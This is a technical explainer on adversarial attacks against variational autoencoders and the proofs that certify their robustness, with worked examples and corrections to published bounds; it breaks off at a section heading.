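# Certified robustness of variational autoencoders as defences against adversarial perturbations

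## Variational autoencoders, attacks on them and what a guarantee can say

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a pair of neural networks. One compresses an input, usually an image, into a short list of numbers called the code, and the other turns the code into a reconstruction of the input. Unlike in an ordinary autoencoder, the code is partly random, so the same image gives a slightly different reconstruction on each pass. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the design, which can also generate new data similar to its training data.

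As with other neural networks, an attacker can often change a VAE's output a great deal with an adversarial perturbation, a small and deliberately chosen change to the input. Since 2021, several research groups have tried to produce certificates, which are proofs that no change below a stated size can move a VAE's output far. Because the latent code is random, a certificate for a VAE usually holds only with a stated probability.

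### Encoder, decoder and noise

The encoder turns an input x into two lists of numbers, a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), with one entry in each list for every coordinate of the code. Together they describe a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution over codes, written q(z | x). The code z is a random draw from it:

z = μ(x) + σ(x)·η

Here η is fresh standard Gaussian noise, and the multiplication runs coordinate by coordinate. If a coordinate has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1, and the draw of η happens to be −1.2, its value in the code is 0.38. The term σ(x)·η is the latent noise. The decoder g then turns the code into the reconstruction g(z) without adding any randomness of its own. Setting η to zero gives g(μ(x)), the mean reconstruction, which is a convenient fixed point to measure from. (In general it is not the average of the random reconstructions, despite the name.)

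Training adjusts both networks to make the following quantity as large as possible, averaged over the training data:

E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The first term rewards good reconstructions. Under the common assumption of Gaussian pixel noise, it is the negative squared error, up to constants. The second term subtracts the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the encoder's distribution over codes and p(z), a fixed distribution that is normally a standard Gaussian. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when the two are identical. The whole expression is called the "evidence lower bound" because it never exceeds the log-probability that the model assigns to the data. Kingma and Welling's later tutorial, *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019), derives this bound.

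For one coordinate, the penalty is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²). At μ = 0, it is zero when σ = 1 and about 1.8 when σ = 0.1, and it grows without limit as σ approaches zero, so training cannot remove the noise entirely. The trained encoder settles between the low noise that improves reconstruction and the higher noise that reduces the penalty.

A VAE might work as a defence mainly because its decoder is trained to produce acceptable reconstructions from noisy codes. Its output should therefore change little when an attacker shifts the code by an amount comparable to the noise. Compression may also help, because a VAE that reduces the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit to 32 numbers has to discard most of the detail, which may include a faint adversarial pattern.

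Neither argument is a proof. An encoder can discard almost all typical variation and still respond strongly to one unusual direction, which is the one an attacker will look for. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration*, even consider compression a source of the problem, since it tends to produce networks that shrink some directions and stretch others.

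The robustness of VAEs matters because other systems use their outputs. *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC* (Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak, 2022) mentions anomaly detection and data compression, and some researchers place a VAE in front of a classifier to protect it. *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (Xu, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) uses as a test case FIRE, a VAE-based system that estimates the radio channel between a base station and a phone. Latent diffusion models, a widely used type of image generator, also work on autoencoder codes, and some detectors of AI-generated images rely on reconstruction error, as described in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer, 2026). For compression, *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders*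 (Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle, 2018) describes a hypothetical contract that looks innocent to the sender but is reconstructed as a different contract.

### The two standard attacks

The usual setting assumes that the attacker knows both networks in full and can add any perturbation δ to the input x, as long as the size of δ stays within a budget ρ.

Two norms are common measures of a perturbation's size. The ℓ2 norm is its straight-line length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The ℓ∞ norm is its largest entry in absolute value. For δ = (0.3, −0.4), the ℓ2 norm is 0.5 and the ℓ∞ norm is 0.4. The two can differ much more in high dimensions. For example, changing every pixel of a 784-pixel image by 0.1 gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.1 but an ℓ2 norm of 2.8. Budgets from two papers are therefore directly comparable only if both use the same norm.

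In a latent space attack, the attacker picks a target image t and looks for a perturbation that makes the code distribution of the altered input resemble that of the target:

minimise KL(q(z | x + δ) ‖ q(z | t)) over all δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ρ

If the two distributions match, the decoder cannot tell the inputs apart and reconstructs the target. Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016), in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, first tried to push the output directly towards the target image, but this produced only blur. Matching the codes worked better, though across 25 pairs of images they found a nearly linear trade-off between resemblance to the target and distortion of the input. VAEs were slightly more resistant than deterministic autoencoders. Willetts, Camuto and colleagues (2019), in *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack*, show a later successful attack, in which a standard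 VAE reconstructs a slightly altered photograph of Hugh Jackman as Anna Wintour.

The maximum damage attack has no target. The attacker tries to push the reconstruction as far as possible from where it should be:

maximise ‖g(μ(x + δ) + σ(x + δ)·η) − g(μ(x))‖₂ over all δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ρ

*Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders* (Camuto, Willetts and colleagues, 2021) introduced the maximum damage attack. Its objective depends on the decoder as well as the encoder, so the attack gains nothing from shifts in the code that the decoder would remove. *Adversarial Robustness of VAEs across Intersectional Subgroups* (2024) later used "maximum damage" to refer instead to an attack that maximises the distance between codes under an ℓ∞ budget.

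Attackers solve both problems approximately, in much the same way. They compute how the objective changes with each pixel, take a small step in the best direction, pull δ back inside the budget if it has left, and repeat. This procedure does not guarantee that the final δ is the worst one within the budget.

### Surviving attacks and having a certificate

A defence has empirical robustness if the attacks tried on it do little harm. It has certified robustness if a proof covers every perturbation within the budget, including those that no existing attack would find.

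Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues' results show that a model's measured resistance can depend heavily on the choice of attack. They scored models on a scale where values near 100 mean high resistance. A plain VAE scored 25 against attacks on the code and 27 against attacks on the output. The best version of DRAW, a recurrent VAE that builds its output in steps, scored 95 against attacks on the code but 47 against attacks on the output.

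Even a well-chosen attack can fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues traced one such failure to layers that shrink their input almost to nothing in certain directions. The attacker's gradient fades as it passes backwards through these layers, so the search stalls at a mediocre perturbation. To preserve some usable gradient, they use an objective that multiplies the distortion of the output by the sum of the distortions at the intermediate layers.

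They tested the new attack on a defence that Kuzina and colleagues had proposed, in which a random search moves each code towards more probable regions before decoding. All the attacks in this comparison took the defence into account. On NVAE, a large hierarchical VAE, the new attack caused up to 102% more output distortion than the strongest older attack, and on a smaller model it caused up to 78% more. The defence still reduced the damage overall, but it was less effective than earlier tests had suggested. Kuzina and colleagues support the defence with a theorem, but one of the theorem's error terms is controlled only in the limit of very small perturbations, so it gives no guarantee for a fixed perturbation budget.

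Certificates, by contrast, can overestimate the worst-case error. Xu and colleagues trained a VAE on attacked images of handwritten digits and evaluated it at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. Its mean squared error was 0.0025 on clean images, 0.0093 under the latent space attack and 0.0102 under the maximum damage attack. They proved an upper bound of 0.0648, which holds with 95% probability over the latent noise and is about six times the worst error that either attack produced. We cannot tell from these figures alone whether the attacks missed much worse perturbations or the bound is loose.

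### Two ways to bound a network

Proofs about neural networks need a way to bound how much a network's output can vary over a whole region of inputs. Most of this work on VAEs uses one of two methods.

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. The function that sends (a, b) to (2a, 0.5b) has Lipschitz constant 2 in the ℓ2 norm, so two inputs that lie 0.1 apart produce outputs at most 0.2 apart. When functions are applied one after another, the product of their constants is a valid bound for the whole chain. This makes the method easy to apply to a network with many layers, but the bound can be very loose. For example, if the function above is followed by one that sends (a, b) to (0.5a, 3b), which has constant 3, the product is 6. Together the two functions send (a, b) to (a, 1.5b), so the true constant is only 1.5.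 The product is too large because it allows for both functions stretching the same direction, while here the first stretches a and the second stretches b.

Interval bound propagation (IBP) starts from a box of possible inputs and computes, layer by layer, a box that contains every possible output. An ℓ∞ budget suits it well, because the set of allowed inputs is already a box. Take the input (0.5, 0.2) with a budget of 0.1, so that a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. Let the first layer compute two values:

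- h = a − 2b, with negative results replaced by zero. Before the replacement h ranges from −0.2 to 0.4, and after it from 0 to 0.4.
- k = a + b, which ranges from 0.5 to 0.9.

If the output is k − h, IBP subtracts the largest h from the smallest k, and the smallest h from the largest k, giving the interval from 0.1 to 0.9. This interval contains the true range, 0.3 to 0.9, but is too wide because no single input gives both the smallest k and the largest h: k is 0.5 only when a = 0.4, and h is 0.4 only when a = 0.6. This slack accumulates over many layers, which is one reason people who want good IBP bounds usually train the network with those bounds in mind.

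### From a fixed label to (r, π)-robustness

For image classifiers, the natural certificate is a guarantee that the label stays the same. A classifier picks the label with the highest score, so a perturbation that lowers the score for "cat" from 0.70 to 0.64 doesn't matter if "cat" still scores highest. The certified radius at an input is the size up to which no perturbation changes the label.

A VAE's reconstruction consists of continuous values, so practically any change to the input changes the output at least slightly, and a certificate that the output stays constant would almost never hold. Tabacof and colleagues had met the same difficulty in studying attacks, because no sharp line separates a failed attack from a successful one. Reconstruction is also random, so two passes of the same image give different outputs even without an attack.

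One could remove the randomness by always decoding the mean code. Barrett, Camuto and colleagues (2022), in *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders*, keep it, on the grounds that the sampling step may be what protects a downstream task. The criterion they use, which generalises one from Camuto and colleagues, allows for both a tolerance and a probability. A VAE is (r, π)-robust at input x to a perturbation δ if

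P[‖reconstruction of x + δ − reconstruction of x‖₂ ≤ r] > π

where the probability is over the latent noise. The robustness margin at x is the largest size up to which this holds for every perturbation. Notation varies between papers. Barrett and colleagues write ε for π, while Xu and colleagues write 1 − δ for the probability and ε for the budget ρ.

A toy VAE with a single pixel shows how the margin depends on r and π. Let the encoder mean equal the input, let σ be 0.1 everywhere, and let the decoder double the code. Let the tolerance be r = 0.5, measured from the mean reconstruction of the unperturbed input. With no perturbation, the reconstruction stays within the tolerance with probability 0.99. A perturbation of 0.1 lowers this to 0.93, one of 0.2 to 0.69 and one of 0.3 to 0.31. The margin is therefore about 0.25 for π = 0.5, but only about 0.12 for π = 0.9. If r were 0.1, there would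 be no margin for either value, because the noise alone would put the reconstruction outside the tolerance more than half the time.

The margin also depends on the reference point. Camuto and colleagues measure from the mean reconstruction, as in the toy example. Barrett and colleagues instead compare two independent random reconstructions, one of the clean input and one of the perturbed input, which counts the noise twice. In the toy VAE, this leaves the margin for π = 0.5 almost unchanged but cuts the margin for π = 0.9 to about 0.06.

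A perturbation that breaks (r, π)-robustness gives an upper bound on the margin, equal to the size of that perturbation, and a certificate gives a lower bound. A failed attack proves neither bound. Barrett and colleagues estimate margins from failed attacks, but they point out that this inference is safe only if the attacker's optimisation is perfect and the number of noise samples is unlimited.

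The probability π is taken over fresh noise drawn after the attacker has fixed δ. At π = 0.9, if an attacker submits the same perturbed image repeatedly, up to one reconstruction in ten may fall outside r without contradicting the certificate. The tolerance r is a distance in pixel values and does not measure changes in meaning. On a 784-pixel image with values between 0 and 1, r = 2.8 permits a faint change of 0.1 in every pixel, but it also permits seven pixels to flip from black to white, which may be enough to alter a pen stroke.

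## A margin from the encoder's noise and slope

The first lower bound on a VAE's robustness margin came from Camuto and colleagues. They set π to ½, so a VAE counts as robust to a perturbation if its reconstruction is more likely than not to land within r of the clean input's mean reconstruction. They call this r-robustness. The bound needs only three numbers, all of which describe the VAE at the clean input x:

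- p is the probability that the noisy reconstruction of x, with no attack, stays within r of the mean reconstruction.
- min σ is the smallest of the encoder's standard deviations at x.
- ‖J‖ is the size of the Jacobian of μ at x. The Jacobian is the table of slopes showing how fast each coordinate of the code mean changes with each pixel. Its size here is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

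The result is

margin ≥ min σ · Φ⁻¹(p) / ‖J‖, to first order

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. It is 0 at p = 0.5, 1.28 at 0.9 and 2.33 at 0.99.

If min σ = 0.1, p = 0.99 and ‖J‖ = 0.5, the numerator is 0.233, a distance in code space. Dividing by ‖J‖ converts it to a distance in pixel space, about 0.47. With p = 0.9 the bound would be 0.26, and with p = 0.5 it would be zero, because the noise alone would use up the whole allowance.

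### The worst possible decoder

A perturbation δ moves the centre of the code distribution from μ(x) to μ(x + δ). Camuto and colleagues assume it leaves the spread σ(x) unchanged, so the attacker can only shift the Gaussian. A code is acceptable if its reconstruction is within r of the mean reconstruction. Before the attack, the code is acceptable with probability p, and r-robustness holds as long as this probability stays above ½ under the attack.

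How fast the slide lowers the probability depends on where the unacceptable codes lie. Mapping them for a real decoder is infeasible in 20 or more dimensions, so the proof assumes the worst arrangement consistent with p. This arrangement follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests. Among all regions that hold probability p before the slide, the one that holds the least afterwards consists of the codes where the code distribution's density after the slide, divided by its density before, is below some cut-off. Any other region with the same p includes codes with a higher ratio in place of some of these, so it holds more probability after the slide.

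For two Gaussians with the same spread, the ratio rises steadily in one direction and is constant at right angles to it, so the worst acceptable region is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) used this argument in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* for classifiers that add Gaussian noise to their input. Camuto and colleagues later applied it in code space.

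With a single code coordinate, σ = 0.1 and p = 0.99, the worst decoder accepts every code up to 0.233 above μ(x) and none beyond. A shift of 0.1 towards the boundary lowers the probability of an acceptable code to 0.91, a shift of 0.2 lowers it to 0.63, and a shift of 0.233 lowers it to exactly ½. In general, a shift of size d leaves a probability of

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

which is above ½ as long as d is less than σ·Φ⁻¹(p). A stricter requirement π fits in easily, by replacing Φ⁻¹(p) with Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(π). For π = 0.9, the margin in the worked example falls from 0.47 to 0.21.

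When the code has several coordinates, the shift in each is measured in standard deviations of that coordinate's noise. A shift of 0.2 is two standard deviations in a coordinate with σ = 0.1, but a fifth of one in a coordinate with σ = 1. The attacker does best by shifting the code along the least noisy coordinate, which is why min σ appears in the formula.

Most decoders are not this bad. In the one-pixel toy VAE described earlier, with r = 0.5, the acceptable codes reach 0.25 to either side of μ(x). The value of p is 0.988, and the formula gives a margin of 0.22, while the true margin is 0.25. The formula slightly underestimates the margin because it treats all the unacceptable codes as lying on the side the attacker pushes towards.

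### From codes back to pixels

It remains to find how large a change to the image the attacker needs for a given shift of the code. For small δ the shift is approximately J·δ, and its length is at most ‖J‖ times the length of δ. To move the code mean by 0.233, the attacker therefore needs a perturbation of at least 0.233/‖J‖. (The paper's appendix prints this inequality the wrong way round, but the theorem itself has the right direction.)

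This step loses some of the margin. The spectral norm of J is the most it can stretch any perturbation, and the Frobenius norm can exceed that by a factor of up to the square root of the number of code coordinates. This factor could reach 4.5 for the 20-coordinate codes that Camuto and colleagues used for handwritten digits, and 8 for their 64-coordinate codes for colour photographs. The formula can lose more of the margin because it combines the noise of the least noisy coordinate with the slopes of all the coordinates.

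Dividing each coordinate's slopes by its own σ and then taking the spectral norm avoids both losses. Suppose an image has two pixels and the code has two coordinates, with σ of 0.1 and 1. The first coordinate responds only to the first pixel, with slope 0.3, and the second only to the second pixel, with slope 0.4. The Frobenius norm is 0.5, so at p = 0.99 the published formula again gives a margin of 0.47, while the tighter version gives 0.78.

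### Why the bound is not yet a certificate

The Jacobian describes the encoder only at x. Camuto and colleagues put everything else in an error term that goes to zero as the perturbation shrinks. They point out that an encoder built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, is exactly linear in some region around x. If the margin fits inside that region, the error term is zero. They don't report checking whether it fits, and if it doesn't, the error term could be large.

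A one-pixel encoder might have slope 0.5 up to a distance of 0.1 from x and slope 5 beyond that. With σ = 0.1 and p = 0.99, the formula gives a margin of 0.47, yet a perturbation of about 0.14 moves the code mean by 0.233. At an input where the encoder is flat, the formula gives an infinite margin. A proof for a fixed budget would need a limit on the slope over the whole ball of allowed perturbations.

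The proof also assumes that the attacker cannot change σ. When two Gaussians have different spreads, their density ratio is constant along curved surfaces, so the worst boundary is no longer flat. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves an adapted version of the lemma for a related problem, in which an attack on an agent acting over many time steps can change the shape of the noise distribution. In a VAE, a change in σ alone could break r-robustness. If a perturbation to the toy VAE raised σ from 0.1 to 0.4 without changing the mean, the reconstruction would stay within the tolerance with a probability of only 0.47.

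Camuto and colleagues support the assumption with an experiment on three standard image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing) and CIFAR10 (small colour photographs). They ran maximum damage attacks with an ℓ2 budget of 10 on 25 inputs for each VAE, then let the perturbation affect only the mean, only σ, or both. Changes to the mean did more damage than changes to σ, and accounted for most of the damage when the perturbation affected both. In a web summary of the work, *The Adversarial Robustness of VAEs*, Camuto describes the approximation as surprisingly faithful.

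That is reasonable evidence about typical attacks, but it cannot rule out an input at which some small perturbation raises σ sharply, as a certificate must. Camuto and colleagues mention that the encoder can instead use the same σ for every input. The assumption then holds exactly, and in their view this usually reduces performance only slightly.

The last problem is that p is an estimate. The procedure draws codes from the encoder's distribution, decodes them and calculates the fraction that land within r. If 99 out of 100 do, the estimate is 0.99 and the margin in the worked example is 0.47. But if the true p were 0.91, the margin would be only 0.27, and a count of 99 or more would still occur about once in a thousand tries. If all 100 land within r, the estimate is 1 and the calculated margin is infinite.

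Cohen and colleagues avoid this by using a lower confidence bound on p instead of the raw fraction. In most of their experiments, they computed the bound from 100,000 noisy samples per image, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. The same correction would be easy to add for a VAE, since each extra sample takes only one pass through the decoder.

### How large the tolerance must be

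There is no margin at all unless p exceeds ½, so r has to be large enough to absorb the latent noise. In their appendix, Camuto and colleagues give a condition for this that applies when the noise is small:

r² > 2 · trace(Σ)

Here Σ is the covariance of the noisy reconstruction, and its trace is the sum of the pixel variances. They call the condition "necessary" for r-robustness, but their proof shows only that it is sufficient. The proof uses Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity exceeds a given level with probability at most its average divided by that level. The average squared distance from the mean reconstruction is trace(Σ), so the squared distance exceeds r² with probability at most trace(Σ)/r². This bound is below ½ when the condition holds, but otherwise the inequality doesn't determine whether the probability is below ½.

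A single pixel with Gaussian noise of standard deviation s is a counterexample to the stronger claim. The supposedly necessary condition is r > 1.41s, but the pixel lies within s of its mean with probability 0.68, so r = s satisfies r-robustness without meeting the condition. The true threshold is r = 0.675s, less than half as large. The margin formula does not rely on the condition, so the mistake matters only to someone who uses the condition to choose r. They would reject tolerances that the VAE can meet.

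### The bound compared with attacks

To test the formula, Camuto and colleagues estimated the margin independently by attacking the networks. They started with perturbations of ℓ2 size 10 and worked downwards. At each size they ran the maximum damage attack with several restarts and drew noisy reconstructions of the attacked image. They stopped once more than half of these fell within r. The attack could change σ as well as the mean. All the networks were small, with two to four layers of 400 units.

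Across five trained networks and 25 inputs, the correlation between the bound and the estimated margin was 0.84 on MNIST, 0.83 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.88 on CIFAR10. The formula therefore seems to be a good guide to which inputs and networks are more robust, and Camuto and colleagues recommend it as a measure of robustness in its own right. Inputs with larger estimated margins also lost less likelihood under attack, although both measurements came from the same attack.

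In absolute terms the agreement is much weaker. The plotted bounds go up to roughly 0.8, while the estimated margins go up to about 4. Camuto and colleagues still call the bound "relatively tight". Camuto's web summary says the plots show that it is a valid lower bound, but they cannot, because the estimates rest on failed attacks, which do not rule out a true margin below the bound. The attacks may also overestimate the margins, which would explain part of the gap.

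The formula suggests that adding encoder noise or flattening the encoder could enlarge the margin. Camuto and colleagues found that penalising the Jacobian directly made the VAEs worse as generative models, which would have made comparisons difficult, so they varied only the noise. They trained VAEs on MNIST with a constant of 0, 0.1, 0.5 or 1 added to σ, and measured robustness at r = 4, equivalent to a change of 0.14 in every pixel. The estimated margin grew with the added constant. The noisier VAEs also assigned a higher likelihood to the original image when the input had been attacked or had random noise added.

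In this experiment, each decoder could adapt to its noise level during training. Increasing the noise after training may instead lower the bound. In the toy VAE, doubling σ to 0.2 doubles min σ but lowers p from 0.99 to 0.79, and the bound falls from 0.22 to 0.16. Camuto (2021), in *Variational Autoencoders*, later attributed part of the benefit of noisier training to a smoother decoder, since the noise acts like a soft limit on the decoder's Lipschitz constant.

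### What β does to the margin

A β-VAE is a VAE whose training objective multiplies the KL penalty by a constant β:

E[log p(x | z)] − β · KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

Setting β = 1 gives the ordinary VAE. Researchers introduced larger values in the hope of "disentangled" codes, in which each coordinate controls one recognisable feature, such as hair colour. *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack*, by the same five researchers, had already shown that a related penalty, on statistical dependence between the code coordinates, made latent space attacks harder. The improvement did not generally come with a noticeable gain in disentanglement. A different explanation, based on the margin formula, is that these penalties raise σ and shrink the Jacobian.

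The effect on σ follows from a theorem about the best possible encoder for a fixed decoder. Dividing the objective by β gives

E[log p(x | z)^(1/β)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

This is the ordinary VAE objective, except that the likelihood now has an exponent of 1/β. The ordinary objective reaches its maximum when the encoder matches the exact posterior, which is proportional to p(z)·p(x | z). The optimum for a β-VAE is therefore

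q(z | x) ∝ p(z) · p(x | z)^(1/β)

Statisticians call this a tempered posterior. When β is above 1, the exponent flattens the likelihood, so the image constrains its code less and the distribution spreads out towards p(z). In the limit of very large β, the code distribution is simply p(z), whatever the image. (A Gaussian encoder can usually only approximate the tempered posterior.)

The argument about the Jacobian is less secure. *On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs* (Kumar and Poole, 2020) approximates the β-VAE objective with one that has no random sampling and includes a penalty of (β/2)·‖μ(x)‖² on the size of the code mean. Camuto and colleagues start from this approximation, rewrite μ(x) as the Jacobian multiplied by x, and conclude that a larger β should lead to smaller Jacobians. The rewriting is exact for ReLU networks without bias terms, but not in general. Even where it is exact,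 the penalty limits the encoder's response only along the direction of x, and an attacker may perturb the input in any direction. Kumar and Poole also derived their approximation for small β, though in their tests it stayed close over a fairly wide range.

A linear model with one pixel and one code coordinate shows both effects exactly. Let p(z) be a standard Gaussian, let the decoder output 3z, and let the pixel noise have variance 1. The tempered posterior then has standard deviation 1/√(1 + 9/β), and the slope of its mean is 3/(β + 9). With the decoder fixed and r = 1, the margin formula gives the following:

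| β | σ | Slope of μ | σ / slope | p | Bound on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.999 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 1.05 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.16 | 4.6 | 0.35 | none |

As β grows, the noise increases and the slope decreases, so their ratio rises about fourteenfold. But the extra noise also lowers p. At β = 10 the reconstruction misses the tolerance more than half the time even without an attack, so there is no guarantee for any perturbation budget, however small. Camuto and colleagues warn that too large a β has this effect in real networks as well. The decoder in a real network adapts to β during training, so the bound need not start to fall as early as in the linear model.

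Their experiments covered β from 0.1 to 10. On MNIST, the encoder variance rose with β and the Jacobian norm fell. (In appendix captions the norm rises, which contradicts the main text and looks like a mistake.) Estimated margins were larger at β = 5 than at β = 0.1 across the dataset, and for VAEs with a large β, the likelihood of the original image stayed high even under strong attacks.

They also computed the bound, which increased with β on all three datasets. This comparison favours larger β because they chose r so that p was 0.9. With p fixed, the bound depends only on the ratio of noise to slope, and a noisier VAE is given a larger tolerance r. In the linear model with p held at 0.9, the bound grows from 0.41 at β = 0.1 to 5.9 at β = 10, but r has to grow from 0.52 to 3.6. In the trained networks, the smallest r at which p reaches ½ also increased with β.

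Attacks on trained VAEs had already shown a similar turning point. In *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack*, latent space attacks on three image datasets became less successful as the weight on the dependence penalty rose above 1. In many cases they became more successful again when the weight was too large, because training then put less emphasis on reconstructing the input well.

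## Guarantees from Lipschitz-constrained encoders and decoders

Camuto and colleagues' formula uses the encoder's slope at a single input, so it cannot rule out a much steeper slope nearby. Barrett and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting the slopes before training. They build the encoder and decoder from layers with known Lipschitz constants, which hold for all inputs, and derive a margin from those constants. In its simplest form, the margin is the same for every input, including inputs unlike anything in the training data.

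The theory needs three constants:

- a is the Lipschitz constant of the decoder g.
- b is the Lipschitz constant of the encoder mean μ.
- c is the Lipschitz constant of the encoder's standard deviation σ, treated as a list of numbers.

If a and b are both 5, a perturbation of size 0.1 moves the code mean by at most 0.5, and that shift moves the mean reconstruction by at most 2.5. A VAE that always decoded the mean code would therefore stay within a tolerance r, with certainty, for every perturbation of size up to

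r/(ab)

For r = 8 this noise-free bound is 0.32. Most of the theory concerns how much of it survives the latent noise.

### From reconstructions to codes

Let z be a random code for the clean input x, and z′ an independent random code for the perturbed input x + δ. The decoder stretches distances by a factor of at most a, so the two reconstructions lie within r of each other whenever the codes lie within r/a of each other. With r = 8 and a = 5, it is enough for the codes to be within 1.6 of each other. The rest of the proof uses no other property of the decoder.

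The difference between two independent Gaussian draws is also Gaussian. The mean of z′ − z is μ(x + δ) − μ(x), whose length is at most bρ for a perturbation of size ρ, and its variance in coordinate j is σⱼ(x)² + σⱼ(x + δ)². The probability that this difference is longer than r/a has no closed formula in general, so Barrett and colleagues derive two upper bounds on it and take the smaller.

One of them comes from Markov's inequality, applied to the squared distance between the codes. The average of that squared distance is the squared length of the shift plus the sum of all the variances. The shift contributes at most b²ρ². For the variances, Barrett and colleagues use the limit (cρ + 2‖σ(x)‖)², where ‖σ(x)‖ is the ℓ2 norm of the list of standard deviations. Dividing by (r/a)² gives

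P[reconstructions differ by more than r] ≤ a²·(b²ρ² + (cρ + 2‖σ(x)‖)²) / r²

Suppose the encoder uses the same σ for every input, so that c = 0, and let ‖σ‖ = 0.1. With a = b = 5 and r = 8, a perturbation of size 0.1 gives an average squared distance of at most 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29, while the limit is (r/b)² = 2.56. The probability of exceeding the tolerance is then at most 0.29/2.56 ≈ 0.11.

Markov's inequality uses only an average, so it cannot exploit the fact that large Gaussian deviations are very rare. The other bound does. By the triangle inequality, the distance between the codes is at most the length of the shift plus the length of the noise. The codes can therefore be more than r/a apart only if the noise is longer than r/a − bρ. Once each coordinate of the noise has been divided by its own standard deviation, the sum of the squares follows a χ² (chi-squared) distribution, the distribution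 of a sum of d squared standard Gaussian draws, where d is the number of code coordinates. For the probability of a large value, Barrett and colleagues take a bound from Inglot (2010), in *Inequalities for Quantiles of the Chi-Square Distribution*:

P[χ² ≥ u] ≤ C(d) · u^(d/2) · e^(−u/2) / (u − d + 2)

Here C(d) = exp(½(d − (d − 1) log d))/√π, and the bound requires d ≥ 2 and u > d − 2. The value of u to insert is

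u = (r/a − bρ)² / (cρ + 2‖σ(x)‖)²

In the same example with d = 10, a perturbation of 0.1 gives u = 30, and the χ² bound on the probability of exceeding the tolerance is 0.0008, far below the 0.11 from Markov's inequality. At a perturbation of 0.2, u is only 9 and the χ² formula exceeds 1, so it gives no useful bound, while Markov's inequality still gives 0.41.

### One margin for every input

A margin follows by asking how large ρ can be before the bound on the failure probability reaches 1 − π. With a fixed σ, Markov's inequality gives

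margin ≥ √((1 − π)(r/a)² − 4‖σ‖²) / b

and the χ² bound gives

margin ≥ (r/a − 2‖σ‖·√u*) / b

where u* is the value of u at which the tail bound has fallen to 1 − π. (Barrett and colleagues leave this one as a condition to solve numerically, which amounts to the same thing.) If the expression under Markov's square root is negative, or the χ² expression is, that bound certifies nothing.

The designer sets every quantity in these formulas. The parameters r and π define the guarantee, and a, b and σ belong to the architecture. Computing the guarantee doesn't require sampling reconstructions or measuring Jacobians, which avoids the errors from both. Barrett and colleagues point out that the designer can even fix σ after training, because the proof uses only its value when the VAE is in use.

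With a = b = 5, r = 8, π = 0.5, ‖σ‖ = 0.1 and d = 10, Markov's inequality gives a margin of about 0.22. For the χ² bound, u* is 11.4 and the margin is about 0.185. Both are well below the noise-free margin of 0.32 even though the noise is small, so most of the loss comes from the proofs rather than the noise.

Using Markov's inequality multiplies the noise-free margin by √(1 − π), even if the noise is negligible. This factor is 0.71 at π = 0.5 and 0.1 at π = 0.99.

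The χ² bound loses through its treatment of the variances. To turn the length of the noise into a χ² variable, the proof needs a single number that is at least as large as the variance of every coordinate. The largest variance would do. Barrett and colleagues use their limit on the sum of the variances instead, which is much bigger when the noise is spread over many coordinates. If the ten coordinates in the example have equal noise, each variance of z′ − z is 0.002, but the number in the proof is 0.04. (Half of that is a separate slip in tightness: for a fixed σ the variances add up to 2‖σ‖², not 4‖σ‖².) The length to subtract from r/a is then 0.68 where 0.15 would suffice. With the largest variance in its place, the formula becomes

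margin ≥ (r/a − σ_max·√(2u*)) / b

where σ_max is the largest entry of σ, and the margin rises from 0.185 to 0.29. If all the noise were in one coordinate, the corrected formula would still give 0.22.

When the variances are equal, the squared distance between the codes follows a scaled non-central χ² distribution. Standard statistical software can evaluate this distribution directly, so neither inequality is needed. The table compares the resulting margins for the same example at three values of π.

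| π | Markov | χ², as published | χ², largest variance | Direct calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.223 | 0.185 | 0.290 | 0.319 |
| 0.9 | 0.093 | 0.158 | 0.284 | 0.307 |
| 0.99 | none | 0.126 | 0.277 | 0.298 |

Noise of this size therefore barely reduces the margin. Raising π from 0.5 to 0.99 shrinks it by only about 7%, much less than the published bounds suggest.

When σ varies with the input, the Markov margin at x is the positive solution ρ of a quadratic equation:

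(b² + c²)ρ² + 4c‖σ(x)‖ρ + 4‖σ(x)‖² − (1 − π)(r/a)² = 0

Barrett and colleagues state this equation correctly in their proof, but their printed solution, both in the theorem and at the end of the proof, has 4‖σ(x)‖ where it should have 4‖σ(x)‖². With c = 5 and the other numbers as before, the correct margin is 0.139, but the printed formula gives 0.114. The misprint is harmless here because it understates the margin whenever ‖σ(x)‖ is below 1. When ‖σ(x)‖ is above 1, the printed formula could certify too large a margin. This cannot happen with the tolerance and constants in the paper's experiments, because neither formula gives any margin for such values of ‖σ(x)‖.

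### What a tolerance of 8 permits

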